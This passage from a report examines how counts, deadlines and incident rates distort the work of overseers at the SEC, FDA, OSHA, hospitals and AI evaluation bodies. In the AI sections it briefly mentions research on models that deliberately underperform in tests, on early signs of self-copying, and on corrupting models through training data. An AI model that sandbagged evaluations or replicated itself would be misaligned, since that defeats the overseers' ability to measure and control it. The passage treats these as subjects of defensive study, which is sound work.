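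The fiscal 2020 weights gave most of their new credit to planned inspections. Planned inspections rose from 45 percent of the total in fiscal 2019 to 50 percent in fiscal 2024. That rise is consistent with the new weights, but the pandemic cut inspections of every kind during those years, and the agency may have wanted more planned work regardless of its scoring system.

OSHA said its pilot showed that weighting kept staff from neglecting difficult inspections, but the announcement included no data. According to EHS Daily Advisor, the agency intended to re-evaluate the 2015 system at least every five years, and it revised the system after four. OSHA has admitted that a plain count misdirects effort, and the incentive is known in exact figures, but there seems to be no outside audit of whether any of the three systems changed what inspectors did.

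Counts also affect individual inspectors in ways that agency totals don't show. Labour inspectors have wide discretion, and some inspectorates try to control it by having supervisors read case files and by making inspectors compete on targets. Competition should make quick cases more appealing, because an inspector who spends a month at a refinery falls behind colleagues who spend it inspecting trenches. Reading case files is a limited safeguard against this, because the files contain nothing about workplaces the inspector chose not to visit.

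### September at the SEC

Much better evidence on behaviour comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law in American financial markets. Each year the SEC justifies its budget request to Congress with a performance report that features the number of cases filed most prominently. Its fiscal year ends on 30 September, so a case filed on 1 October counts towards the next year's total.

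*The SEC's September Spike* (Donelson, Kubic and Toynbee, 2023) covers more than 13,000 enforcement actions from fiscal 2000 to 2020. An even spread would put about 8 percent of cases in each month. September's share was 17.0 percent in an earlier draft, which the researchers summarised in *The SEC's September Enforcement Spike* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The published version gives a median of 16 percent, according to excerpts in *SEC Enforcement's "September Spike"* (Dunshee, 2023). Filings peaked in the last week of September.

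Summaries of the research differ on when the spike is largest. The blog post on the draft says it grows when the year's count is ahead of the previous year's. The published paper, which should take precedence, reports the opposite. Cooley PubCo's *ICYMI column from Matt Levine on SEC Enforcement's silly season* (2023) quotes a passage saying the spike is larger when totals are "behind pace to meet last year's case total". Texas McCombs' *Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less*, a summary from the university where two of the researchers work, agrees and adds that SEC attorneys confirmed that the agency uses the previous year as a benchmark.

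A larger spike in years that were behind is what one would expect from people trying to reach a number, whereas a larger spike in years that were already ahead could just mean that busy years stay busy to the end. The larger spike in years that were behind also means that the SEC had something close to a target, with a ratchet effect, even though nobody had set one.

Staff filed some cases in September that they would otherwise have filed in October, but too few to explain the whole increase. Investigations continued at a steady rate all year, so the increase did not come from more wrongdoing in September. The spike was smaller in a new chair's first year, when Congress tends to be more patient, and larger when the party that did not hold the White House led oversight of the SEC. An ordinary office routine would not explain these political differences.

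The SEC filed more cases in September with the same staff by choosing different kinds of cases. In the draft's figures, 50.0 percent of September cases included an allegation under Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, compared with 55.4 percent in other months. Defendants had cooperated in 22.5 percent of September cases and 14.5 percent of the rest. September cases more often named only companies, which spares staff from proving what a particular person did, and less often ran alongside a criminal prosecution. These differences appeared only in years with a large September spike, which is strong evidence that the case count caused them, because a seasonal habit would have shown up every year.

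The shift is moderate. Half of September's cases still alleged fraud, and staff may return in the spring to complex cases they put aside in September. The data cover only cases that the SEC filed, so they omit any difficult investigation that staff dropped early because it would never add to the total. The study may therefore understate the harm done by judging the SEC on its case count.

Defendants who settled in September also got better terms. The researchers estimate an average discount of about $132,000, compared with average sanctions of $270,000 in other months. Texas McCombs puts the total discount at $48 million over twenty years, which is small beside the $4.16 billion in penalties the SEC reported for fiscal 2014 alone. The effect on defendants' behaviour may matter more. Some defence lawyers told the researchers about a "September sale", and a lawyer who knows of it can delay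 negotiations until the SEC needs to close cases, using the agency's own metric to bargain for better terms.

In 2026, new leaders at the SEC rejected case counts as a measure of its enforcement work. Announcing its fiscal 2025 results, the SEC (2026) complained that it had misapplied resources in earlier years to "pursue media headlines and run up numbers". Its main example was a series of 95 actions against firms that had failed to keep records of staff messages. These brought $2.3 billion in penalties but, in the new leaders' view, involved no direct harm to investors. Their account needs some caution, because they were criticising their predecessors and had their own low total of 456 actions to explain. The total fell to 348 in fiscal 2026.

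If the count alone had caused the September spike, rejecting that metric should have flattened it. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026), the consultancy Brattle Group, which counts cases in its own way, found 99 actions in September 2026 out of an estimated 308 for the fiscal year, or 32 percent. That is about twice the share in the earlier research. A government shutdown in the first six weeks of the fiscal year and the resignation of the head of enforcement in March may explain the increase, since both would push cases towards the end of the year. Staff may also suspect that Congress still counts cases. One such year does not overturn the findings from twenty-one earlier ones, but it is a reason to keep looking for causes other than the metric.

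### What counts as one case

Besides choosing easier cases, an agency can raise its count by counting the same case more than once. *Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja, 2016) reviewed fifteen years of SEC enforcement. The SEC had celebrated fiscal 2014 as a record year, with 755 actions, but that total included second and third proceedings against the same defendant for the same misconduct, such as a hearing to bar someone from the industry after a court had already ruled. These repeat proceedings rose from 23 percent to 34 percent of the total over the period. Without them, enforcement stayed level between 2002 and 2014.

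The effect varied by area. Of the 144 actions over the sale of securities that the SEC reported for fiscal 2010, 69 were repeat proceedings. The SEC's penalty total had similar problems because it included fines that other bodies had imposed and collected, and sums that the SEC had waived because the defendant could not pay.

Repeat proceedings can be worthwhile, since barring a fraudster from the industry protects future clients. But Congress mistook a growing amount of follow-up for a growing effort against wrongdoing. Velikonja also found that, over many years, the SEC had shifted towards violations it can prove without showing intent. Donelson and colleagues, who studied changes within a year, also found a move towards easier cases. Velikonja's long-term trend could have another explanation, because the SEC had a declared policy at the time of pursuing minor violations to deter major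 ones. An agency could adopt such a policy without caring about its statistics.

Velikonja found weak numbers at other agencies too. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, reported that it cooperated with criminal prosecutors and other authorities in 100 percent of investigations. But it counted only the investigations it had referred to them, which made that result almost certain. She recommended that Congress stop threatening budgets over yearly fluctuations, and that someone other than the agency choose the measures.

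The SEC's enforcement chiefs accepted part of this criticism. In their annual report for 2018, quoted in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post, they wrote that raw totals of cases and fines "cannot adequately measure the effectiveness of an enforcement program". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how the SEC produced its figures. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019) found that the enforcement division had written procedures for recording cases in its database but none for compiling the public report. Staff decided in meetings which accomplishments to highlight, and could not document that they had prepared and reviewed the report as they described. The SEC agreed to write procedures and did so in November 2020, with a form certifying the steps and data sources behind each figure.

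GAO's remedy makes the count more reliable but leaves the incentive to pursue easy cases, because they still raise the total. The SEC now publishes first and repeat proceedings separately, which helps more. According to the SEC's results for fiscal 2026, 113 of its 348 actions were repeat proceedings, or 32 percent, up from 15 percent the year before. The separate counts let readers see that first proceedings fell from 303 to 235.

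### Models tested

The UK government's AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute, also reports on its own output. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, reported evaluations of 16 models. At the end of the following year, *Our 2025 year in review*, by Beaumont (2025), who had become director, raised the figure to more than 30. It listed ten achievements, including a first report on trends in AI, the largest study to date of a way to corrupt a model through its training data, testing tools that other governments use, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

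Neither account mentions a target for the number of models tested, so ministers may or may not have set one. The SEC's experience suggests that an agency can be judged by volume even without a target. The SEC had no quota, but it published a total every year, and its funders read that total. The same could happen at an AI institute. Beaumont's heading for the testing work, "We tested more frontier AI systems than ever before", invites a comparison with the next year.

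The 30 models are a running total since the institute began, so they include the first 16. "More than 30" leaves at least 15 for the later period, which was slightly longer than a year, and the published figures do not establish that the yearly pace rose. It is also unclear from the accounts whether an updated version of a model counts again, or how much testing a model needs before it is counted. A model that the institute checked for one danger in an afternoon could count the same as one it studied for months.

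A count of models tested would favour some risks over others because some testing methods need far more resources than others. Ilott and Leung describe three methods. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble randomised trials, ordinary people attempt a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure whether having the AI improves their results.

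Suppose that an automated test takes 50 staff hours per model and an uplift study takes 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the contrast is plausible. A thousand hours would add 20 models to the count through automated tests and one through an uplift study. Under OSHA's plain count, the advantage of a quick inspection was 5 to 1, or 14 to 1 on the higher estimate of effort. Dangers that a standard set of questions can detect, such as knowledge of chemistry or skill at breaking into computers, would do well. Several others would do badly:

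- whether a model really helps a novice carry out an attack, which requires human participants
- whether a model hides its abilities during tests, which requires new methods and may produce no clear answer
- how a model affects people who use it for months, which nobody can test in a week
- whether a model that the institute has already tested becomes more dangerous after an update, if retesting earns no credit

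Nobody appears to have measured such a skew at the UK institute or its counterparts abroad, and some of the institute's own work is evidence against one. In 2025 it published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, which must have taken far more effort than many routine evaluations and would add few models to its count. It also developed ways to detect models that underperform on purpose, and a test for early signs that a model could copy itself. This work suggests that raising the number of models tested is not the institute's main motive, although some of it may have earned a different kind of credit, since the persuasion study appeared in *Science*.

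The institute also has less control over its count than the SEC does. The SEC can choose among thousands of possible violations, while only a few companies make advanced models, so the institute's staff have less room to raise the number by picking easy items. But a count also makes the institute more dependent on developers' goodwill, because each refusal of access may lower it. An institute that needed a higher count would have a reason to accept a few days with an incomplete version of a model. A developer that understood this could offer late or narrow access, much as defence lawyers wait until September to settle with the SEC.

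Secrecy makes the count more important. Ilott and Leung explain that the institute cannot publish all its results, because they often contain sensitive material, and that it never certifies a model as safe. Outsiders therefore have little to judge it by except how many models it tests. A reader can compare mine inspectors' public citations with what later happened at the mine, but may learn only that an unpublished evaluation took place.

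The method that revealed the September spike could work here, given monthly records of the staff hours spent on each risk and each kind of test over a period that included a budget decision or an annual review. If the count influenced the work, short automated tests should take up a larger share of the hours as the review approached, especially in years when the total was behind. The institute's first-year account lists cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous action, safeguards and effects on society as the areas its tests covered, but it does not give the number of models tested in each area or the hours spent. Outsiders can see that the total rose from 16 to more than 30, but not which risks the institute tested for in the additional models.

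## Judged by speed: deadlines and short testing windows

When a reviewer misses a deadline, the people waiting for the decision know the next day, but a missed hazard can stay hidden for years, as earlier examples showed. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), describe the dilemma this creates for a public agency. If it misses deadlines, it faces a budget cut that is certain, measurable and quick. If it rushes and decides poorly, its reputation may suffer, but that damage is hard to measure and slow to appear. They studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has records of when it decided on each drug and how the drug later fared. Research on AI has shown that small testing budgets hide what a model can do, but there is little evidence on how deadlines change an evaluator's choices.

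A deadline can lead a reviewer to skip worthwhile checks, as an invented example shows. Suppose one more month of checks would lower the chance of missing a serious hazard from 6 percent to 4 percent. If a miss does 100 units of harm, the extra month prevents 2 units on average. If the delay does the public 1 unit of harm, the month is worth taking. But suppose the reviewer is sure to get 1 unit of blame for lateness and, as in the earlier example of false alarms, takes the blame for only one miss in five. The extra month then prevents an average of 0.4 units of blame for misses but adds 1 unit for lateness, so the reviewer finishes on time. That means dropping some checks, and the safest ones for the reviewer to drop are those nobody will notice are missing.

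### The FDA's review clocks

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Critics mostly complained that it was slow to approve drugs it was going to approve anyway. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency worked to deadlines. It had six months to review "priority" drugs, which treat conditions that lack a good alternative or improve clearly on existing treatments, and twelve months for standard ones. After Congress renewed the law in 1997, the standard limit fell to ten months.

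The FDA's goal was to decide on 90% of applications by the deadline. According to KFF Health News' 2008 report *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Congress tied renewal of the fees to whether the agency met its deadlines, and the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA would spend on drug reviews that year. Once a drug missed its deadline, it could no longer count towards the annual goal, so the agency had much less reason to hurry its review. This is the threshold effect described earlier, with the deadline as the threshold.

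To test whether the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour, Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the agency was to approve a drug still awaiting approval, controlling for staff numbers and the largest companies. Under the six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth.

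Approvals of priority drugs remained common in the seventh month, so they did not fall sharply right after the deadline. Standard drugs provide a better test because their deadline changed from twelve months to ten. The peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, which had previously been a quiet month. A natural rhythm in the work would not have shifted by two months when the deadline did. As with the SEC's September filings, the timing is strong evidence that the FDA's staff were working to meet the metric.

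### Safety problems after approval

Bunching does harm if the decisions made near the deadline are worse, and a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn suggested that they were. KFF Health News reported that the FDA approved 313 drugs between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. Of those 97, 14 (14 percent) later had a severe safety problem, meaning that they left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Only 7 of the other 216 (3 percent) had such a problem.

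The FDA disputed the study's approval dates, saying they differed from those in its own database, and prepared a detailed letter to the journal. Clark Nardinelli of the FDA and others published the agency's response that year. The dates matter a great deal because the finding rests on 21 drugs. If the FDA had actually approved four of the 14 problem drugs outside the two-month window, the rates would be 11 percent and 5 percent, and the gap would shrink from more than fourfold to about twofold.

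Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety. She called them "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready. A spokesman added that managers had permission to miss a deadline when they needed to. But they had received that permission only earlier that year, after the period the study covered, so it is weak evidence of how reviewers behaved before then.

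Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs. They compared approvals in the last two months before a deadline with approvals at all other times, and adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition, the company's experience and the year. The ranges in the table come from their published standard errors.

| Event after approval | Estimate for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95 percent range |
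|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form from sale | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is very uncertain. Safety withdrawals are so rare that the true increase could be anywhere from modest to enormous. The 2012 study also doesn't independently confirm the 2008 one, since most of the drugs in the two studies must be the same.

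Another possible explanation is that risky drugs take longer to review, so the drugs still waiting as the deadline approached were the worst ones from the start. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and those were presumably no easier to review. The results also held up when Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on characteristics that might predict a last-minute approval, and when they separately compared deadline approvals with approvals at the same stage of review before 1992. Reviewers may still have known something about the late drugs that no database recorded, and statistical adjustment can't rule that out. Carpenter said in 2008 that nobody could point to a single drug and say that two more months would have made the difference.

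If the deadline did cause harm, it most likely did so at the end of the review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff described a rush to finalise labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that the agency was less likely to take a drug to an advisory committee once deadlines existed. Drugs it approved just before the deadline seemed even less likely to get a committee review, though that result was statistically significant in only one of two models. They suggest that these changes at the end of the review could plausibly explain any harm, but they did not test this.

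It would mean part of the problem lay in the warnings, not in the decision to approve. When the FDA adds a black-box warning three years after approval, a less hurried reviewer might have put it on the first label.

Both studies leave out the drugs that the FDA turned down. A reviewer can also meet a deadline by sending an application back to the company for more work, which risks the agency's reputation much less than a bad approval does. If deadlines also led to hasty refusals, patients lost useful drugs, and neither study could detect that loss.

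### What patients gained

The average drug review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to figures KFF Health News cites. Getting an effective drug more than a year earlier greatly benefits someone who is ill, and any estimate of the harm from deadlines has to be weighed against that benefit. The fees also paid for staff, so the deadlines don't account for all of the improvement. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005.

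In the 2008 study, 14 of the 97 deadline drugs had severe problems. If they had had problems at the same rate as the other drugs, about 3 would have. So if the deadlines caused the whole difference, they added roughly 11 problem drugs among a total of 313, while patients waited less for most of the rest. Whether the deadlines did more harm than good depends on how many people took those 11 drugs and what happened to them, which these counts don't measure. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net benefit may have been positive.

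They object that some of the harm fell on the people the deadlines were supposed to help. They quote an AIDS activist who had worked for faster approval and later regretted that toxic drugs had reached the market without rigorous evidence that they worked. The activist was speaking of faster approval in general and did not mention deadlines. In 2008, Carpenter suggested relying less on deadlines and more on a big increase in full-time staff, which would keep some of the speed without a date at which the incentive suddenly changes.

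### The last inspection of the day

Time pressure can affect an overseer even without a formal target. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed thousands of food safety inspections of restaurants and similar premises by local health departments. The inspectors had no quota of violations to meet. With each further inspection in a day, they cited 3.15 percent fewer violations. When an inspection was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time, they cited 5.07 percent fewer.

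These effects are small for any one visit, but they add up over a day. If the first effect compounds, an inspector cites about 12 percent fewer violations at the fifth stop of the day than at the first, and about 16 percent fewer if the fifth might also run late. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors were leaving cleaner premises until last and found that this did not explain the decline.

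They attribute the steady decline to fatigue, since a strict inspection takes physical and mental effort. The drop near the end of the shift is consistent with inspectors wanting to go home. Rest or a lighter schedule should help a tired inspector, whereas one who wants to leave on time would respond to a finishing time that adjusts to the work. A count of violations is an imperfect measure of danger, like the activity counts described earlier.

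The finding probably applies to people who read records of an AI model's behaviour, since that work is also repetitive and requires judgement, but Ibanez and Toffel did not study them. Automated tests run without tiring until they reach whatever limit somebody has set.

### Up to thirty days

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told US officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced new AI models for "up to 30 days". This testing window comes before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so a public launch may come later still. The order also sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security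 Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered. The order expressly gives the government no power to require a licence.

The 30-day limit was a compromise. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that a leaked draft had allowed 90 days, and the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had wanted 14. The limit is also only a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for three days would still comply with the order's wording.

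The White House went through the finished framework with leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and that officials from various parts of the administration would share the review. The framework excludes models that developers release for anyone to download. Evaluators can test those for as long as they like after release, but by then nobody can recall them.

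Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This helps because test results from an early version may not apply to the one people eventually use. But it also means the government tests when a bad result is most disruptive, with a launch date set and customers waiting. The FDA's label reviews were in a similar position.

Another reported rule could shorten testing overall. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment and employees would have limited access to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. The rule would close a known gap, since companies sometimes use powerful models internally before anyone outside has examined them. But the published accounts don't make clear whether it also applies to the company's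 safety testers. If it does, the government's testing would replace a month of the developer's testing instead of adding to it.

One case from before the framework was finished gives an idea of the pace. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to hold back the wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes press reports that the administration cleared the wider launch by 8 July, twelve days later. Officials had, however, seen the model's capabilities before the preview began. In these accounts, neither side describes what anyone tested during the twelve days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited release "bad news" and said the company was working towards general availability as fast as it could. The delay therefore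 had a prominent public critic from the start, but nobody comparable was drawing attention to hazards that a longer review might have found.

The order does not say how anyone will judge the government's reviewers, so it is too early to say they are judged by speed. Unlike the FDA, they lose no fees if they are late, and the order gives them no formal power to refuse a release. But the government has used other powers. The Cato Institute (2026) recounts that Anthropic, another developer, said it had tested a model with officials and received assurances about its safety before the government imposed export controls on the model. According to the institute, the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert-led evaluation. Although the institute opposes the system, the episode suggests that the completed review resolved little for either the developer or the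 government.

The most important difference between FDA drug review and government testing of AI models is that the AI evaluators have to run their own experiments within the testing window. A drug company runs its trials before it applies, so the FDA spends its review time reading and discussing the results. A shorter deadline therefore leaves AI evaluators with less evidence as well as less time to deliberate.

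### Which tests go first

Because the framework is unpublished, we have to infer the likely losses from how long each kind of test takes. Automatically scored question sets would fit within almost any deadline, but human uplift studies would not, because evaluators have to recruit novices and give them time to attempt a dangerous task. Evaluators could start early with a previous version of the model, but then they would not be testing the one about to launch.

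Expert elicitation is also slow. Specialists try to draw out a model's full ability by varying the instructions, supplying tools and learning from its failures. They may need weeks to discover that a model that seemed unable to do a task was just badly set up. A team in a hurry can spend a single day on this and still truthfully report that experts examined the model.

Repeat runs are easy to cut because the report looks much the same without them. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 50, ten attempts have an 18 percent chance of showing it, and a hundred have an 87 percent chance. (A later section deals with what a test that finds nothing can prove.)

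The best evidence concerns long tasks for AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own. Evaluators limit how long an agent may work, usually by capping the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *More compute, more capability*, which reports the results of raising those limits. About 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber tests were solved only when the agent could use 10 million tokens or more. On public software tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25 percent.

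AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore stops the longest tasks first, and those are likely to include the most dangerous ones. AISI measures an agent's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes four times out of five. For the most advanced models on its cyber tests, that length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

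Processing tokens also takes time. The middle column below assumes that an agent processes 500 tokens a second, including the tokens it reads. That speed is invented, and real speeds vary widely.

| Tokens for one attempt | Time for one attempt at the assumed speed | What evaluators saw with this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.4 hours | Cyber tasks of about 2 hours |
| 30 million | 17 hours | The minimum for any model to complete a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours |
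| 50 million | 28 hours | Cyber tasks of about 14 hours |
| 1 billion | 23 days | Progress on rebuilding software that would take an engineer weeks |

At this speed, the 90 days in the draft order would have allowed time for three of the longest attempts in a row. The final order allows time for one, and the 14 days that some in the industry wanted would not be enough for any. Evaluators can run many attempts in parallel, so repeats are limited more by money than by time, but this doesn't shorten a single long attempt, because each step depends on the one before.

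AISI's results show what tests with small budgets miss, but not that deadlines are why the budgets are small. In an earlier account of the same problem, AISI explained that limits on steps, tokens, time or spending keep tests affordable and comparable. These limits used to do little harm, because older models got stuck early and more tokens mostly added to the bill. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so tests with the same limits now miss more, and an evaluation team that kept its old schedule would have fallen behind. For models from the past year, AISI's estimate of how fast cyber abilities are growing was about 60 percent higher with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

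More time does not improve scores on every test. On a set of health questions, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token budget. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. An evaluator with a fixed window could therefore use fewer tokens on tests where scores have levelled off and more where scores are still rising. AISI has released a tool that, according to its list of publications, stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where uncertainty is high. It is also trying to predict the results of runs that need a lot of compute from runs that need less, but it is not yet clear whether this can work.

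Delay does harm in AI, as it does in medicine. The order gives trusted partners early access so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and it names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that need such tools. Each week of testing leaves them without the tools for another week. Meanwhile, an attacker may get a similar model elsewhere, so a longer testing window is not automatically safer. Under any deadline, evaluators can report how the score changed as the budget grew. If the score was still rising when they stopped, the last figure is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

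## Judged by low incident numbers: when looking harder looks worse

Evaluators who have more time usually find more failures. That works in their favour unless someone judges them, or the organisation they check, by how few failures there are. A low count can mean that little went wrong or that nobody looked closely. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared those that search hard for failures with those that don't. For AI developers, the evidence is one revealing training run. There are also new reporting laws, but nobody seems to have measured their effects.

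### What a hospital quality committee answers for

American hospital boards usually delegate oversight of patient safety to a quality committee. According to Mort's *Quality Committees Matter More During Times Like These* (2026), the committee makes sure the hospital has plans for quality, follows regulations, reviews adverse events and carries out improvements. Its members question managers but do not manage anything themselves. Under the American Hospital Association's *Quality and Professional Affairs Committee Charter* (2008), a sample for hospitals to adapt, the committee approves a dashboard of indicators, compares the results with the hospital's goals and industry benchmarks, and sends a summary to the full board.

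The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires hospitals to track quality indicators, including adverse events. Mort, the chief medical officer of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, points out that quality has no equivalent of the financial margin. Committees instead use a mix of published ratings, accreditation results and death rates, each of which misses some problems.

Hospitals can also lose money over some indicators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. Its *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* scores hospitals on five infection rates and on ten complications counted from billing claims. Hospitals in the worst-scoring quarter lose 1 percent of their Medicare payments for the year. Because the cut-off is relative, a hospital can lose money without getting worse if other hospitals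 record fewer problems. In March 2026, the ten complications still included blood clots around the time of surgery, more than twelve years after a large study concluded that the clot rate was a poor guide to quality.

### Hospitals that scanned more found more clots

After an operation or injury, a clot can form in a deep vein, usually in the leg, and it can kill if it travels to the lungs. Doctors try to prevent clots with drugs or compression devices and can detect them with ultrasound and other scans. Many clots cause no symptoms. *Surveillance or no surveillance*, a trial protocol, cites a study of injured patients who had weekly scans. Doctors had not suspected 86 percent of the clots found in that study.

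The number of clots on a hospital's record therefore depends on how often its doctors scan, and hospitals that scan more appear to perform worse. The surgeon Elliott Haut and the critical care specialist Peter Pronovost defined this surveillance bias in a 2011 commentary, quoted in HealthExec's *JAMA commentary*, as "the more you look, the more you find".

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues tested for this bias in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (2013), using Medicare claims from 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals in 2009 or 2010. If the clot rate measured quality, hospitals that were better at prevention should have had fewer clots.

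Hospitals that gave the recommended preventive treatment more often had somewhat higher clot rates, though the link was weak, explaining only about 4 percent of the variation. The researchers also ranked hospitals on signs of quality such as size, accreditations and improvement programmes. The top quarter gave preventive treatment to 95.5 percent of patients and the bottom quarter to 93.3 percent. Yet after adjustment for risk, the top quarter recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients and the bottom quarter 4.8.

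The pattern was much stronger for scanning. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients. The quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000. That is about one clot for every six scans in the first group and every twelve in the second. The lower yield suggests that doctors in the second group also scanned patients with weaker signs of a clot, or none. If they had scanned more only because more of their patients had symptoms, their scans should have found clots about as often as the first group's. The comparison is rough, since one patient may have several scans.

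The data come from before the clot rate affected Medicare payments, so although they are good evidence that the metric can mislead, they cannot establish that it changed what hospitals did. In an interview for *What do you do when evidence changes?* (2013), Bilimoria's team worried that hospitals would respond to the metric by scanning less, or by giving preventive drugs to low-risk patients, who could then bleed dangerously. None of the clot studies described here measured whether hospitals scanned less once the rate affected payments.

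### Two hospitals with the same true rate

In an invented example, two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients, and 20 patients at each hospital develop a clot. At each hospital, four of the clots cause symptoms and are found, and the other 16 are silent. Hospital A scans only patients with symptoms. Hospital B also scans half of the remaining patients and finds eight of the silent clots. Doctors treat every clot they find. Of the silent clots they miss, one in eight travels to the lungs, causes symptoms and is recorded.

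| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True number of clots | 20 | 20 |
| Found because of symptoms | 4 | 4 |
| Found by routine scans | 0 | 8 |
| Missed at first, found after reaching the lungs | 2 | 1 |
| Clots on record | 6 | 13 |

Hospital B has more than twice as many clots on record as Hospital A but half as many lung clots from missed cases. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of clots that staff find, which is 30 percent at A and 65 percent at B. Someone who sees only the recorded rates, 6 at A and 13 at B, can't work out the true rate or the share found.

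Now suppose B halves its true number of clots by improving its preventive care. It records about 6.5 per 1,000 and still ranks below A, where nothing has changed. B could have recorded 6 per 1,000 by stopping its routine scans instead of improving care, but this would have led to a second lung clot.

The example assumes that finding a silent clot helps the patient, but doctors disagree about that. Drugs that treat clots can cause bleeding, and some clinicians regard routine scans as unnecessary and too expensive. So B may not be the better hospital, but ranking hospitals by clot rate would put it lower whether or not its scans helped patients.

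### What the follow-up studies settled

One objection to the 2013 study was that billing claims can record clots wrongly and contain little information about how ill the patients were. Sicker patients get more clots and more scans, so a hospital with many of them could be mistaken for a case of surveillance bias. To answer this, *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) used clinical records from 208 hospitals. It adjusted for more than thirty facts about each patient, according to *VTE No Measure for Hospital Quality*, a report on the research.

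The hospitals that scanned most still recorded more clots within 30 days of surgery, in 1.92 percent of patients compared with 1.13 percent at the hospitals that scanned least. The scanning rate was the only hospital characteristic significantly linked to the clot rate. The gap was 1.7-fold, down from 2.7-fold in the first result. Poor data may have exaggerated the first result, although the 208 hospitals were also a different and much smaller group.

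Even with better records, it is unclear whether hospitals record more clots because they scan more or scan more because their patients have more clots, since doctors also scan patients because a leg has swollen. The same research group found in *Evaluation of hospital factors associated with hospital postoperative venous thromboembolism imaging utilisation practices* (Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2014) that teaching status, the local risk of malpractice suits and the local market were among the main influences on scanning, and these have little to do with how many patients have clots.

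*Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (2015), a study of 25,975 surgical patients at 79 veterans' hospitals, gives some support to the opposite view. Hospitals that scanned more again recorded more clots during the stay, but the correlation was modest, accounting for about 11 percent of the variation. Hospitals that scanned more did not have fewer clots after discharge. Hospitals with more clots during the stay also had more afterwards, which suggests that some of them scanned more because their patients really did have more clots. The link between clots during and after the stay was only just statistically significant and rests on 114 clots after discharge.

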